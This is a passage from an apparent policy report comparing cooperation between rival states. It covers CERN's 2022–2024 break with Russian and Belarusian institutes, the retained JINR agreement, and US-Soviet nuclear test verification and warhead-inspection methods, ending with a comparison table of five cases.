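The Soviet Union and its allies responded to CERN by founding their own international laboratory, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), in 1956 in Dubna, about 130 kilometres north of Moscow. CERN began working with JINR the next year, and the two exchanged staff and equipment throughout the Cold War, according to CERN Courier's *CERN-JINR reciprocal observers* (2015).

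CERN made its first formal agreement with the Soviet Union itself in 1967. Under it, Western European physicists worked near Serpukhov, south of Moscow, on what was then the world's most powerful accelerator, and CERN supplied some of the equipment. CERN therefore had at least as much to gain from the agreement as the Soviet Union did.

Russia signed a new agreement with CERN in 1993 and later helped to build the LHC, for which CERN made it an observer. Its in-kind contributions included more than a million brass shell casings for the CMS detector, taken from a Soviet navy stockpile left over from the Second World War (*With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*, Physics Today, 2024).

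Before 2022 CERN had sanctioned a country only once, when it suspended cooperation with Yugoslavia during the Bosnian war, after a UN Security Council resolution in 1992. It did not sanction the Soviet Union for invading Afghanistan. In December 2014, nine months after Russia annexed Crimea, the Council welcomed JINR as an observer.

### How the agreement ended

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 8 March the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions (CERN, 2022). On 25 March it stopped giving contracts of association to newcomers from Russian and Belarusian institutes, cancelled or suspended joint events, and withdrew CERN's scientists from committees in both countries. By then CERN's managers had in effect halted exchanges of money, materials and staff. But Russian physicists who already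 worked on the experiments could continue.

Ending the cooperation altogether took longer because CERN's agreements normally last five years and renew automatically for another five unless one side gives written notice at least six months before the end. Russia's agreement dated from 2019. According to CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), the Council declared in June 2022 that it intended to end the agreement when it expired, but it left itself free to reconsider if the course of the war changed.

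CERN's agreement with Belarus was due to expire on 27 June 2024 and its agreement with Russia on 30 November. Each would continue until 2029 unless CERN gave notice six months earlier, by 27 December 2023 for Belarus and the end of May 2024 for Russia. The Council postponed the decision in October 2023 and made it on 15 December, at its last meeting before the first deadline. CERN (2023) announced that all relations with Russian and Belarusian institutions would end on the expiry dates.

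The science agreement between the United States and China had lapsed because the two governments did not renew it. CERN's agreement with Russia would have continued unless a two-thirds majority voted to end it.

The Geneva Observer reported an "overwhelming" majority, with 17 members voting against continuing cooperation and six abstaining: Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland. If the rule counted all 23 members, as it had in June 2022, the motion needed 16 votes and would have failed if two of the 17 had abstained. Belarus would then have stayed for another five years, while opponents of Russia's agreement could have tried again before the end of May.

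Russia was easier to remove because it was not a member. The convention does allow members to be expelled, also by a two-thirds vote, but only for failing to fulfil their obligations under the convention, such as paying their contributions. Lawyers could dispute whether invading another country counts. CERN didn't need to accuse Russia of breaking any of the laboratory's rules, because either side could end a cooperation agreement without giving a reason.

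### The Council's reasons

In its resolutions, the Council justified the measures entirely by the war. It condemned the invasion, recalled that CERN's founders wanted nations to pursue science together in peace, and declared that aggression by one country against another "runs against the values for which the Organization stands". In March 2022 the Council described its decisions as an expression of solidarity with Ukrainians, according to the European Physical Society's *CERN Council takes further measures in response to the invasion of Ukraine*. None of these texts mentions a risk that Russia might acquire sensitive technology.

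CERN's actions also fit a protest better than a precaution, because a laboratory worried about leaks would have cut off access first. CERN instead let Russian institutes keep working on the experiments for more than two and a half years after the invasion, and when they left, it gave their doctoral students another year of access to data.

Some governments may have had further motives. They instructed their delegates, and the Council met behind closed doors. CERN also told its members that it had identified about 100 potential "security problems". Two sources confirmed the figure to The Geneva Observer but would not explain the phrase. It might have referred to the safety of scientists who had criticized the war, the risk that others would join Russia's war effort, or something else.

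### Employer instead of passport

CERN's December 2023 resolution applies to institutes, so scientists of Russian nationality who work for institutes in other countries may stay. In principle, a French physicist on the staff of a Moscow institute would have had to leave. NASA's 2025 ban, by contrast, was based on Chinese nationality.

Before the war, about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes and JINR worked with CERN. AP's *Atom-smashing CERN to 'terminate' work with Russia, Belarus* reported that nearly 7% of some 18,000 researchers had links to Russian institutions. CERN's spokesperson Sophie Tesauri told Chemistry World that by the time of the final decision, fewer than 500 users still had a Russian affiliation, and most of them didn't live near Geneva. Those users made up under 3% of CERN's community.

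For those who did live there, losing a Russian affiliation meant losing the right to work at CERN and therefore, in many cases, the right to live in the area. Colleagues spent more than two years finding them jobs at other institutes. CERN gave priority to people who could not safely go home, some of whom had signed statements against the Russian government, and to those it needed to run the accelerator or the experiments. In August 2023, CERN told its members that 55 scientists were "mission critical" for the LHC. Physics Today reported that about 90 people found new affiliations in Europe or the United States.

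The rule was harder on young physicists than on established ones, whose contacts abroad could offer them posts. About 100 doctoral students had to leave, with a year's access to CERN's data to finish their theses. Joachim Mnich, then CERN's research director, said CERN would consider extensions. Students who hadn't yet started at CERN could join only if they first found a place at an institute outside Russia and Belarus.

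### Lost money, parts and know-how

Russia had been paying 2.3 million Swiss francs a year (about $2.7 million) towards running the experiments, Mnich told Physics Today. It had also promised components worth about 50 million francs for upgrades to the accelerator and detectors. heise online's *CERN* gives the annual sum as 2.7 million francs, or about 4.5% of the experiments' running costs, and says CERN would need at least 40 million francs more by 2028 because Russian parts would not arrive. Either way, the loss was small compared with CERN's annual budget of over 1.2 billion francs.

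Replacing the people was harder. Scientists from Russian institutes had helped to design, build and operate the ATLAS detector, and in the last year of cooperation they handed over their tasks to colleagues elsewhere. The Budker Institute of Nuclear Physics in Novosibirsk expected to finish its handover by November 2024. Europeans in the Galileo project had worried about what China would learn before it left, whereas CERN wanted to learn what the Russian scientists knew before they left. Mnich thought this transfer of knowledge had succeeded in most cases, but conceded that "there may be exceptions where science will suffer."

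### The dispute over author lists

A paper from one of the large LHC experiments can have thousands of authors, each listed with an institute. After Russia invaded Ukraine, some physicists refused to be listed as authors beside colleagues from Russian institutions, according to Research Professional News' *Poland’s science ministry says collaboration policy of Belle II experiment violates funding*. The big experiments put their papers on hold. Research Professional News' *A physics experiment in Japan is allowing Russian co-authorship* reported that researchers estimated dozens of ATLAS papers were held up.

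The four large LHC collaborations agreed on a compromise in February 2023, which Parsamyan and Tessarotto (2023) reproduce in slides for another CERN experiment. Authors from Russian and Belarusian institutes and from JINR kept their names on the papers, with a personal identification number, but a note that the author belonged to an institute "covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN" replaced the institute's name. Journals received the full list of institutes privately.

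Belle II in Japan and BaBar in the United States instead replaced everyone's affiliation with an identification number, according to *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023). Poland's science ministry then objected that Belle II's policy broke its funding rules.

The LHC compromise treated scientists separately from their institutions, as the Council did ten months later when it let Russians with other employers stay. The compromise also hid information that readers might want, including those who study which countries contribute to physics. John Ellis, a theorist at King's College London who worked at CERN for 38 years, was more worried that after the break Russians might lose the right to be named as authors of results they had helped to produce. CERN promised departing scientists another year as authors, the same as for anyone else who leaves an experiment.

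### JINR, the exception

CERN kept its agreement with JINR, the laboratory in Dubna. JINR is an intergovernmental organization with 16 member states, mostly in Eastern Europe and Asia, so legally it isn't a Russian institute. Its rules allow only peaceful use of its results, a commitment that *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) compares with CERN's own. In June 2022, however, CERN acknowledged that JINR had close ties to the Russian government, which provided most of its funding.

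The Council had suspended JINR's observer status in March 2022. CERN's agreement with JINR was due to expire on 27 January 2025 and, like its agreement with Russia, would renew automatically, so members had to decide by July 2024 whether to give notice.

The campaign to end CERN's agreement with JINR was fiercer than the one over Russia's own agreement, and technology played a larger part in it. Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's delegate to the CERN Council, had represented his country at JINR for more than twenty years. He told The Times in early June 2024 that JINR gave Moscow "a backdoor" through which spies could reach the latest science, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN*, a translated investigation by the science outlet T-invariant. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on ATLAS, pointed out that JINR worked with at least 78 Russian institutes under Western or Japanese sanctions for trying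 to obtain supplies for the Russian military. Nearly 80% of JINR's budget and 93% of its employees came from Russia.

A week before the vote, Vladimir Putin visited Dubna with Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of his security council. Putin praised the institute and linked cooperation between science and industry to the country's security, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*. CERN's spokesperson, Arnaud Marsollier, replied in general terms that CERN did only peaceful research and had already severely reduced its relations with JINR.

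JINR kept its agreement with CERN because ending it required a two-thirds majority. T-invariant reported that 13 of the 23 members voted to end the agreement, three short of the 16 needed, and that a similar attempt had failed in March. Many countries abstained. Only Hungary clearly opposed exclusion, and its delegate, László Lengyel, said this was about continuing a research partnership that worked.

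The result is little evidence of whether the spying charge was justified. Grynyov offered no public example of a technology that had leaked through JINR, and since CERN publishes its results, a spy would have had to seek skills, unpublished designs or contacts. But the statistics on JINR's staff and partners weaken the idea that it is an international body that happens to be in Russia.

In practice the exception is narrow. In *News from the June 2024 CERN Council Session*, CERN's director-general confirmed that JINR would continue to take part but that the restrictions of March 2022 would remain (Gianotti, 2024). Existing projects can go on, but JINR and CERN can't start new ones, and only JINR scientists who were already involved with CERN may work there. As those scientists retire, JINR's presence will shrink without another vote.

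Some physicists had hoped that colleagues from Russian institutes could stay on at CERN by taking a second post at JINR. Mikhail Kovalchuk, president of the Kurchatov Institute, forbade his staff to do so and called the break with CERN a "gift" that would bring trained people home. He has been much warmer towards ITER.

CERN's agreement with JINR renewed itself in January 2025 and will run until January 2030 under the usual five-year term. In mid-2026 CERN was still telling JINR's staff, in *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* (MPAs are associated members of personnel), that their participation continued under the 2022 restrictions. JINR's observer status remains suspended. Other laboratories have moved closer to JINR. JINR (2026) announced in February that KEK, Japan's main accelerator laboratory, had signed a cooperation agreement in Dubna that provides for academic exchange and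 joint projects.

### Whether scientists should pay for their government's war

Supporters of the break argued that it was aimed at institutions that had taken sides. In March 2022 the Council condemned Russian institutes that had publicly backed the invasion. Hryn'ova described the choice as whether to keep working with institutes that supported the war and did military and dual-use research. In a November 2023 letter, physicists in the CERN Baltic Group (2023) told their delegates that renewing the agreements could harm their own community's participation. One Council member called the view that science should stand apart from politics "a red herring" and pointed to Oppenheimer.

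Opponents replied that the people at these institutes would lose their careers, and that many of them had opposed the war. Hundreds of Russian physicists working with CERN had signed a protest against the invasion, at some risk. Science4Peace, a forum that physicists set up in spring 2022, argued that sanctions on science put no pressure on the Russian government and isolated its critics. Hannes Jung, one of its founders, and Sasha Glazov, a physicist from Dubna who works in Germany, also feared that young Russians shut out of CERN would end up in military research. Kovalchuk's "gift" remark gives this worry some support, since he expected to benefit from Russian scientists' return, but he also had good reason to present a loss as a victory.

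Much of this disagreement is about the purpose of a boycott. If the aim is to change Russian policy, the objection that it puts no pressure on the Kremlin is serious, and measurements of past scientific boycotts are relevant to it. But the Council justified its measures mainly as condemnation and solidarity, which don't depend on Moscow changing course. The opponents have a stronger argument when they object that the measures mostly hurt people who had no influence over the war.

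They also disagree about the Cold War precedent. Ellis and others point out that CERN worked with Soviet physicists through decades of confrontation, and Ellis complained that politics could now end peaceful cooperation. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting American scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successors, answered that the war in Ukraine is "a hot war". That distinguishes 2022 from most of the Cold War, but it doesn't explain why CERN took no action over the Soviet war in Afghanistan, which was also a hot war. In 2022, unlike then, nearly all of CERN's members were supporting the country under attack, and Ukraine was itself an associate member.

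Science4Peace also asked in February 2024 whether countries such as China would still invest in international projects if they might one day be excluded. China is still working with CERN. In late 2026 a CERN delegation went to Beijing and renewed a memorandum with a group of 25 Chinese universities and research institutes (孙, 2026, *欧洲核子研究中心与中国机构签约，机制性对话重启*). Chinese teams are supplying detectors, accelerator parts and computing for the upgraded LHC, which CERN plans to run from 2030 to 2041. But a memorandum commits China to far less than a founding share in a new collider would.

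## Nuclear verification: American and Soviet scientists testing each other's instruments

In 1988, American and Soviet weapons scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions, although they could hardly discuss their work with each other without breaking the law. Of the five cases, this one comes closest to AI safety research between rivals, because the objects that the partners wanted to check contained the dangerous knowledge. CERN, by contrast, had little to hide from its Russian physicists.

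### Weapon locks in the 1960s

Long before that, the United States told Moscow about permissive action links, its locks against unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. It began fitting them to its weapons in Europe in 1962. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, since a rogue Soviet officer was a danger to Americans.

Bucknall and colleagues write that Washington decided to share the basic design of its nuclear weapon locks, but what it shared seems to have been closer to an idea than a blueprint. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, spoke publicly about the locks at the University of Michigan. From this kind of disclosure, a Soviet engineer could learn that a lock could block the arming process until a higher commander released a code. The codes, the circuits and the way each lock fitted its warhead stayed secret. The Soviet Union later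 developed its own blocking devices, but it is unclear how much the American disclosure contributed.

The locks were easy to share because neither country had to look at the other's weapons. Checking a limit on weapons is harder, because somebody has to measure them.

### Why the Americans wanted to measure at the test site

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They also agreed for the first time to share data on their testing programmes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017). But neither ratified the treaty for 16 years, mainly because they disagreed about how to verify compliance.

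The United States had planned to estimate Soviet yields from seismic waves that reached stations outside the Soviet Union. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) explains that the State Department put the uncertainty of this method at a factor of two, so 95 out of 100 estimates for a test at the 150-kiloton limit would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A test at twice the limit had about one chance in 40 of looking legal, and two such tests had about one chance in 1,600 of both looking legal. Earlier administrations thought the method was accurate enough, but the Reagan administration did not.

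Reagan's officials wanted to use a method called CORRTEX, which measures the shock wave in the rock near the bomb. According to *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, engineers lower a cable into a second hole drilled roughly 50 feet (15 metres) from the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Electronics at the surface keep sending pulses down the cable and time the echoes from the crushed end, which shows how fast the shock is travelling.

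A bigger explosion drives a faster shock. In a simplified model that Lamb sets out, the speed of the shock front is

D = A × [1 + (Rt / R)^1.5]

where R is the distance from the explosion and A is a constant that depends on the rock, about 2.8 kilometres per second in granite. Rt grows with the cube root of the yield. In granite it is 3.8 metres for one kiloton and about 20 metres for 150. So at 15 metres, the shock from a 150-kiloton bomb moves at about 7.2 kilometres per second, while the shock from a 75-kiloton bomb moves at just under 6. The constants differ between kinds of rock, so the monitoring side also needs geological data from the site.

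Moscow preferred seismic monitoring, which kept Americans away from its bombs. Moscow had a reasonable technical case, since Lamb reports that the best seismic methods could cut the uncertainty in yield estimates to a factor of 1.3 if the Soviet test site were properly calibrated. But calibration required an explosion of known yield, so even the less intrusive method depended on some access.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

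In 1987 specialists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories went to Geneva to help the diplomats. They proposed that each side try its methods at the other's test site. At the Moscow summit in May 1988, the two foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, signed an agreement to do this. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the experiment as the first chance for scientists from the two countries' laboratories to meet and work together.

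The Americans exploded a bomb in Nevada on 17 August 1988, in a test called Kearsarge, and the Soviets exploded one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Scientists from both countries measured both explosions. The Americans used CORRTEX, and the US Air Force flew in 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes) of equipment for it for the Semipalatinsk test, according to the James Martin Center's *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. The Soviets brought a trailer of their own equipment to Nevada, including shock-wave instruments. Both sides also recorded seismic waves.

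The scientists did not estimate the yield from radioactive debris, though this might have been the most accurate method. Lamb explains that it may require some knowledge of the bomb's design and can reveal more about the design than the host wants known. Before anyone travelled, the two sides chose to measure shock waves and seismic waves instead, which limited what a visitor could learn.

However, an instrument cable a few metres from a nuclear explosion can pick up its electrical pulse as well as its shock wave, and the timing of the pulse reveals something about how the bomb works. On the day of the Semipalatinsk test, the White House said the experiments had shown the "nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988), but two years later the protocol to the treaty required "anti-intrusiveness devices" on the equipment.

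The American fears are well documented because the Senate had to approve the treaty. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) warned that Soviet intelligence could use inspections to steal secrets about American weapons and to target American inspectors in the Soviet Union. Under the protocol, the United States could escort Soviet visitors at all times, control their travel and contacts, examine their equipment and search their luggage. The committee complained that the government had not yet fully assessed the risks at the Nevada site. The Soviet government published no comparable account of its worries, but it had the same reasons to protect its bomb designs and was admitting Americans to a closed military site.

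### What the experiment changed

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. Each side could now inspect the other's test site for any explosion above 35 kilotons and take shock-wave measurements for any above 50. The 35-kiloton threshold made cheating more expensive. The Senate committee considered a scenario in which the Soviets hid a 300-kiloton explosion in a huge underground cavity, which muffles seismic waves. Under the old rules, they would only have had to make it look like 150 kilotons, but under the new ones they would have had to make it look like about 35 to avoid an inspection. The committee thought that digging such a cavity would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

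The on-site measurements also improved remote methods. American experts used them for calibration, learned more about the geology of the Soviet sites, and lowered their estimates of past Soviet yields. Americans had suspected violations partly because they had misjudged the rock at those sites. The committee concluded that it could rule out any major Soviet violation since 1976, although a few slight ones remained possible.

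The United States never used its new rights at a Soviet test, because the last one took place in October 1990, two months before the treaty took effect. The contacts between scientists may have been the experiment's more lasting result. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada and later became Russia's minister for atomic energy, considered the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists more important than the monitoring methods. Such contact also transfers know-how, but in this case both governments wanted some of it.

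### Why a detector can reveal too much

The next problem was to check the weapons themselves, or the plutonium from them, without an explosion. Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a good detector can identify them from outside a container. In July 1989 American physicists from a private environmental group, working with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, held a germanium detector against a missile launcher on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. Within minutes the detector showed both plutonium and enriched uranium in the warhead. The measurement confirmed that the warhead was real, but it also revealed information about the design.

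In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the two countries could place their surplus weapons plutonium under permanent IAEA inspection. Converting the plutonium into unclassified shapes first would have taken decades. But inspecting it in classified shapes risked revealing weapon design information to inspectors from many countries, and Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear-armed states from helping others to acquire nuclear weapons.

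The partners first looked for a way to measure the plutonium without any risk of revealing secrets. They reviewed every method the IAEA used. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, writes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that each method could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. So the partners chose an information barrier, a device that hides the sensitive measurements and shows only an agreed result. They also decided not to establish whether an object was really a warhead component, which would have required more sensitive comparisons. The device would only check three properties, known as attributes, of whatever the host had put in the container.

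| Question | Instrument | Agreed test |
|---|---|---|
| Does it contain plutonium? | Gamma-ray detector | Present or absent |
| Is the plutonium weapons-grade? | Gamma-ray detector | At most one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239 |
| Is there enough of it? | Gamma-ray detector and neutron counter | Mass above a minimum set for each site |

### Inside an information barrier

Suppose a container holds 4 kilograms of weapons plutonium, and the agreed minimum is 2 kilograms (both figures are invented). The host's staff place the sealed container in a shielded chamber with the two instruments. The gamma-ray detector compares the strength of the rays from different isotopes, which shows that 6% of the plutonium is plutonium-240. The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is therefore about 0.064, which passes the second test.

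Plutonium-240 often splits without any outside trigger and releases neutrons in small bursts. The neutron counter calculates from the pattern of bursts that the container holds 240 grams of plutonium-240. The computer divides 240 grams by 6% to get a total of 4 kilograms, which is above the minimum, and shows another pass. The inspector learns that the container holds more than 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, but not how much more or its exact composition. If somebody opens the equipment during the measurement, a security system shuts it down.

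The partners had to fix the minimum in advance, because an inspector who could change it between measurements could find the secret mass in about ten readings by halving the possible range each time.

The same secrecy creates a problem for the inspector. If the machine shows only "pass", a dishonest host could rig it to pass everything, including scrap metal. The host, meanwhile, worries that an inspector's machine might store or transmit the measurements. The host can prevent this by building the machine itself, and Shea reported that the host country would have to manufacture all such instruments and certify that they did not leak information. But the IAEA would then have to trust equipment made by the state it was inspecting. Shea called authentication, the inspector's check that the equipment is genuine, the IAEA's most challenging task.

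Testing the machine with plutonium samples designed to pass or fail each attribute was a partial check. It would catch a machine that always showed a pass, but not one with a hidden switch. Under another proposal, the host would build several identical copies, and the IAEA would take one away to examine and seal the others. If the host rigged one copy in ten and inspectors chose at random which to examine and which to use, the rigged copy would have only a one-in-ten chance of going into service. Rigging more copies would increase the risk of the IAEA finding one. Having the IAEA build the machine and the states review it could have taken up to 18 months.

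Joint design helps with both worries because each side knows what every part is for and can object to anything unnecessary. The finished machine still has to be checked, since a faulty or doctored component can replace a sound one.

### Britain and Norway: designing with a partner that has no weapons

Between 2007 and 2015, Britain and Norway tested whether a country that had no nuclear secrets of its own, and was not allowed to learn its partner's, could help to build an information barrier. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes two prototypes, one built in each country from a joint design. They used ordinary commercial electronics, which are easier to inspect, and showed a green or red light before deleting the data. The inspector could ask the host to replace a module and then take the old one apart, but could not examine a module that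 had processed secret data.

The partners tried the prototypes in a role-playing exercise in Norway in June 2009. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb, and Britain played "Luvania", the inspecting state. The bomb was a mock-up with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, so nobody could leak a real design. Torland took the inspectors' phones and watches, gave them numbered notepads, and read their notes before they left. Torland's staff made the measurements under the inspectors' supervision, and both devices worked.

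A second exercise, in Britain in December 2010, went worse. The countries swapped roles, and the British hosts had orders to put security first and not to volunteer information. They would not share plans of the building or explain how the containers were made, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether a seal or a detector would catch cheating. The inspectors left without a clear understanding of the facility, as Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports. Even when an information barrier protects a measurement, inspectors need to know about the rooms and routes around it.

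The 2015 paper distinguishes trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, an evidence-based judgment that one would notice cheating. Verification between rivals has to work with little trust. But inspectors may mistake good relations with their hosts for confidence in the procedure.

By 2014 Britain and Norway had tested the device on real plutonium, including samples at Dounreay in Scotland, and had written its software in two programming languages to see which was easier to check. They still called it a research tool and listed obstacles to using it in the field. Norway's part shows that a partner can help design the device without knowing the secret it will measure, but the two countries are allies, and neither expected the other to sabotage the equipment.

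### Verifying a warhead without measuring its design

An information barrier measures the secret and then hides it, so its reliability depends on the electronics. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, proposed a method that never records the secret. The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

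The inspector wants to know whether a warhead matches a template, meaning another warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Neutrons pass through the warhead and strike a grid of detectors behind it, forming an image like an X-ray. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a count that, added to the template's count at that point, makes about 1,000. If 300 neutrons should get through at one point, the host preloads 700. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 1,000, and the inspector sees a blank image. If someone has removed some of the plutonium, 400 neutrons might get through instead of 300, and the detector would show 1,100. The preloads also need the random variation of a real neutron count, or the final pattern would reveal information about the warhead.

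A dishonest host could adjust the preloads to hide the missing plutonium. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors that should be identical, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the template and which on the warhead under test. A doctored set has an even chance of ending up behind the template, where the picture would no longer be blank. The host's chance of going undetected falls by half with each repetition, to about one in a thousand after ten.

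The host has a reason to present a genuine warhead, because only a fake produces an image that can reveal secrets. But the method needs a genuine template. If the host substitutes a fake at the start, every matching fake will pass. Inspectors might reduce this risk by picking a warhead at random from a deployed missile as the template, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. Goldston, Glaser and others demonstrated the principle in 2016 with patterns of aluminium and steel cubes, but no state has used the method on a warhead.

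### How the cooperation ended

The Trilateral Initiative never inspected any weapons plutonium. By late 2001 the United States and Russia had almost settled a model agreement with the IAEA, and they had arrangements for first use at Mayak in Russia and at Savannah River in South Carolina. Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, blames technical differences, political attention shifting to a separate plutonium agreement in 2000, and the arrival of the Bush and Putin administrations, which cared less about the project. One technical difference was that the Americans wanted to submit whole weapon cores, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first. In September 2002 the partners announced that the work was complete. In a later conference abstract, Shea wrote that the new administrations had decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away".

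The partners' final report found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out verification. This was somewhat generous, because the partners had not settled how to authenticate the equipment or what to do if a container failed the test. The initiative ended for political reasons before these problems could stop it. Russian and American specialists kept working on a prototype and demonstrated it in 2009. Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that the model agreement could still serve as a basis for new ones.

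American weapons laboratories' exchanges with Russia lasted longer than those with China. After 1991 they helped Russian laboratories secure plutonium and uranium against theft. They began a smaller exchange with Chinese laboratories in the mid-1990s, which included a 1998 demonstration in Beijing of methods for guarding nuclear material. The exchange ended the next year, amid the spying charges in the Cox Report.

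The exchange with Russia broke down over Ukraine. The crisis affected every part of the dialogue between the two countries, according to *Dialogue on Nuclear Nonproliferation under Trump Administration* (2025), a study from the PIR Center, a Russian think tank. The United States cut back scientific contacts after Russia annexed Crimea, and in December 2014 Russia ended most of the joint work on securing its nuclear material. In October 2016 Russia suspended an agreement on nuclear research and another under which each country was to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, enough for thousands of warheads. It withdrew from the plutonium agreement in 2025.

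## What the five cases have in common and where they differ

The space station has two rows in this table because the United States admitted one strategic rival, Russia, and kept out the other, China.

| Case | Who joined | Entry price | What partners kept back, and how | Exit rule | Known leaks | What the rival did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo | China, as a paying partner from 2003 | A promise of about €200 million, of which it paid a fraction | The secure signal, which required a separate agreement | Renewed every five years unless one side gave notice; no right to a seat in the successor body | Some European components, according to a US embassy cable; Swiss clocks, through a legal sale outside the project | Completed BeiDou, begun in 1993 |
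| ITER | China and Russia, as founding members | One eleventh of the construction cost each, mostly in kind | Older trade secrets, and anything national export law forbids | Members may withdraw but still owe their construction share; no expulsion | None on public record; members share most new know-how by design | Both stayed; China is also building its own tokamak |
| Space station: Russia | A partner from 1993 | Giving up a sale of rocket-engine know-how to India | Data beyond what a partner needed, through export law and restricted-use notices | One year's notice; no expulsion | Russia reportedly sold some of its own spacecraft technology to China | Stayed through two wars |
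| Space station: China | Never admitted | None offered | Most bilateral work with NASA since 2011, through a spending law | Congress must renew the ban every year | American companies' advice on a failed rocket, in 1996 | Built Tiangong, planned since 1992 |
| CERN | Russia, as an observer | Money, staff and components | Very little, since CERN publishes its results | Renewed every five years unless one side gave notice | None on public record | Lost access in 2024; some of its physicists changed employers to stay |
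| Nuclear verification | The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), as equals | Admitting the other side to a test site | Bomb designs, through the choice of instruments, escorts and information barriers | No joint body to leave | None on public record | Russia ended most joint work from 2014 |

### Partners that need each other's parts

Joint projects between rivals seem to survive a political crisis when each side needs what the other makes. The space station, whose two halves cannot easily operate alone, kept running after Russia invaded Ukraine, and ITER still needs Russian components. China contributed mainly money to Galileo, and Europe could do without that money.

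CERN is a counterexample to this claim. It ended its cooperation with Russia even though Russian institutes had promised components and employed people who ran the detectors. But CERN had more than two years to reassign their tasks and could afford to replace the parts. The space station's partners couldn't have spent two years looking for another engine supplier while the station lost altitude. Dependence probably protects a project only when finding a replacement would take longer than the project can wait.

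American and Soviet weapons scientists cooperated without this kind of dependence. Each team brought its own instruments and needed only permission to enter the other side's test site. Their joint work went ahead when both governments wanted it and stopped when they lost interest.

Some publication data fit the narrower version of the claim. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *The influence of geopolitics on research activity and international collaboration in science* that NASA's joint astronomy papers with Russia generally kept rising after the invasion, while the US Department of Energy's joint particle physics papers with Russia dropped sharply. They suggest that other countries would lose a lot without Russia's experience in space but could do particle physics without it. This explanation is only a guess, since astronomers don't need Russian thrusters to write joint papers.

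A country also finds it harder to punish a partner it depends on. Congress had to relax its own sanctions over Iran because NASA needed seats on Russian spacecraft.

### Limits written in at the start

A limit on access should last longer if the partners agree on it at the start, since they would all have to consent to changing it. Europe withheld Galileo's secure signal from China in the 2003 agreement, and China apparently never got it. The designers of information barriers likewise had to fix the pass mark before anyone took a measurement.

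The Wolf Amendment is the clearest counterexample. Congress added it thirteen years after the partners signed the space station agreement. According to *Bad Idea*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, Congress has kept renewing it since Frank Wolf retired in 2014. Its opponents don't dispute that it works as a barrier. Hart (2025), in *Argument That the Wolf Amendment Should Be Repealed*, complains that it has all but ended Washington's ability to use space diplomacy with China. The annual renewal probably helps the clause survive, because a legislator who wanted to drop it would have to defend doing China a favour.

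The agreements for Galileo, ITER and the space station also preserve national export controls, so a government can add limits later by tightening its own rules, without asking its partners. This makes it hard to compare early limits with late ones, since the founding agreements already allowed the late ones.

A limit on joint projects can also stay in force without preventing transfers. The best-documented transfers in the table bypassed these limits, going through a Swiss clockmaker, an American satellite maker and, reportedly, Russia.

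### What excluded rivals do next

China finished BeiDou after it lost its place in Galileo, and it built Tiangong after the United States kept it out of the space station. Critics of American policy often connect these exclusions to the Chinese projects that followed. Hung (2022), a Hong Kong lawyer, calls China's exclusion from space cooperation "fruitless and unwarranted". An article in The Space Review argues that repealing the Wolf Amendment would reduce China's incentive to develop space technology independently.

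The dates in the table mean that exclusion did not start either programme. To show that it made China work faster, critics would need evidence that China changed its budget or timetable in response, and the public record contains little of this.

Russia's departure from CERN counts against the claim that excluded rivals build their own alternatives, because Russia has not built a substitute for the Large Hadron Collider. Two years is far too short to build one, but the cost would also deter most governments. Britain, which could rely on an ally's system, gave up on building its own. China could afford both of its programmes and had wanted them for years.

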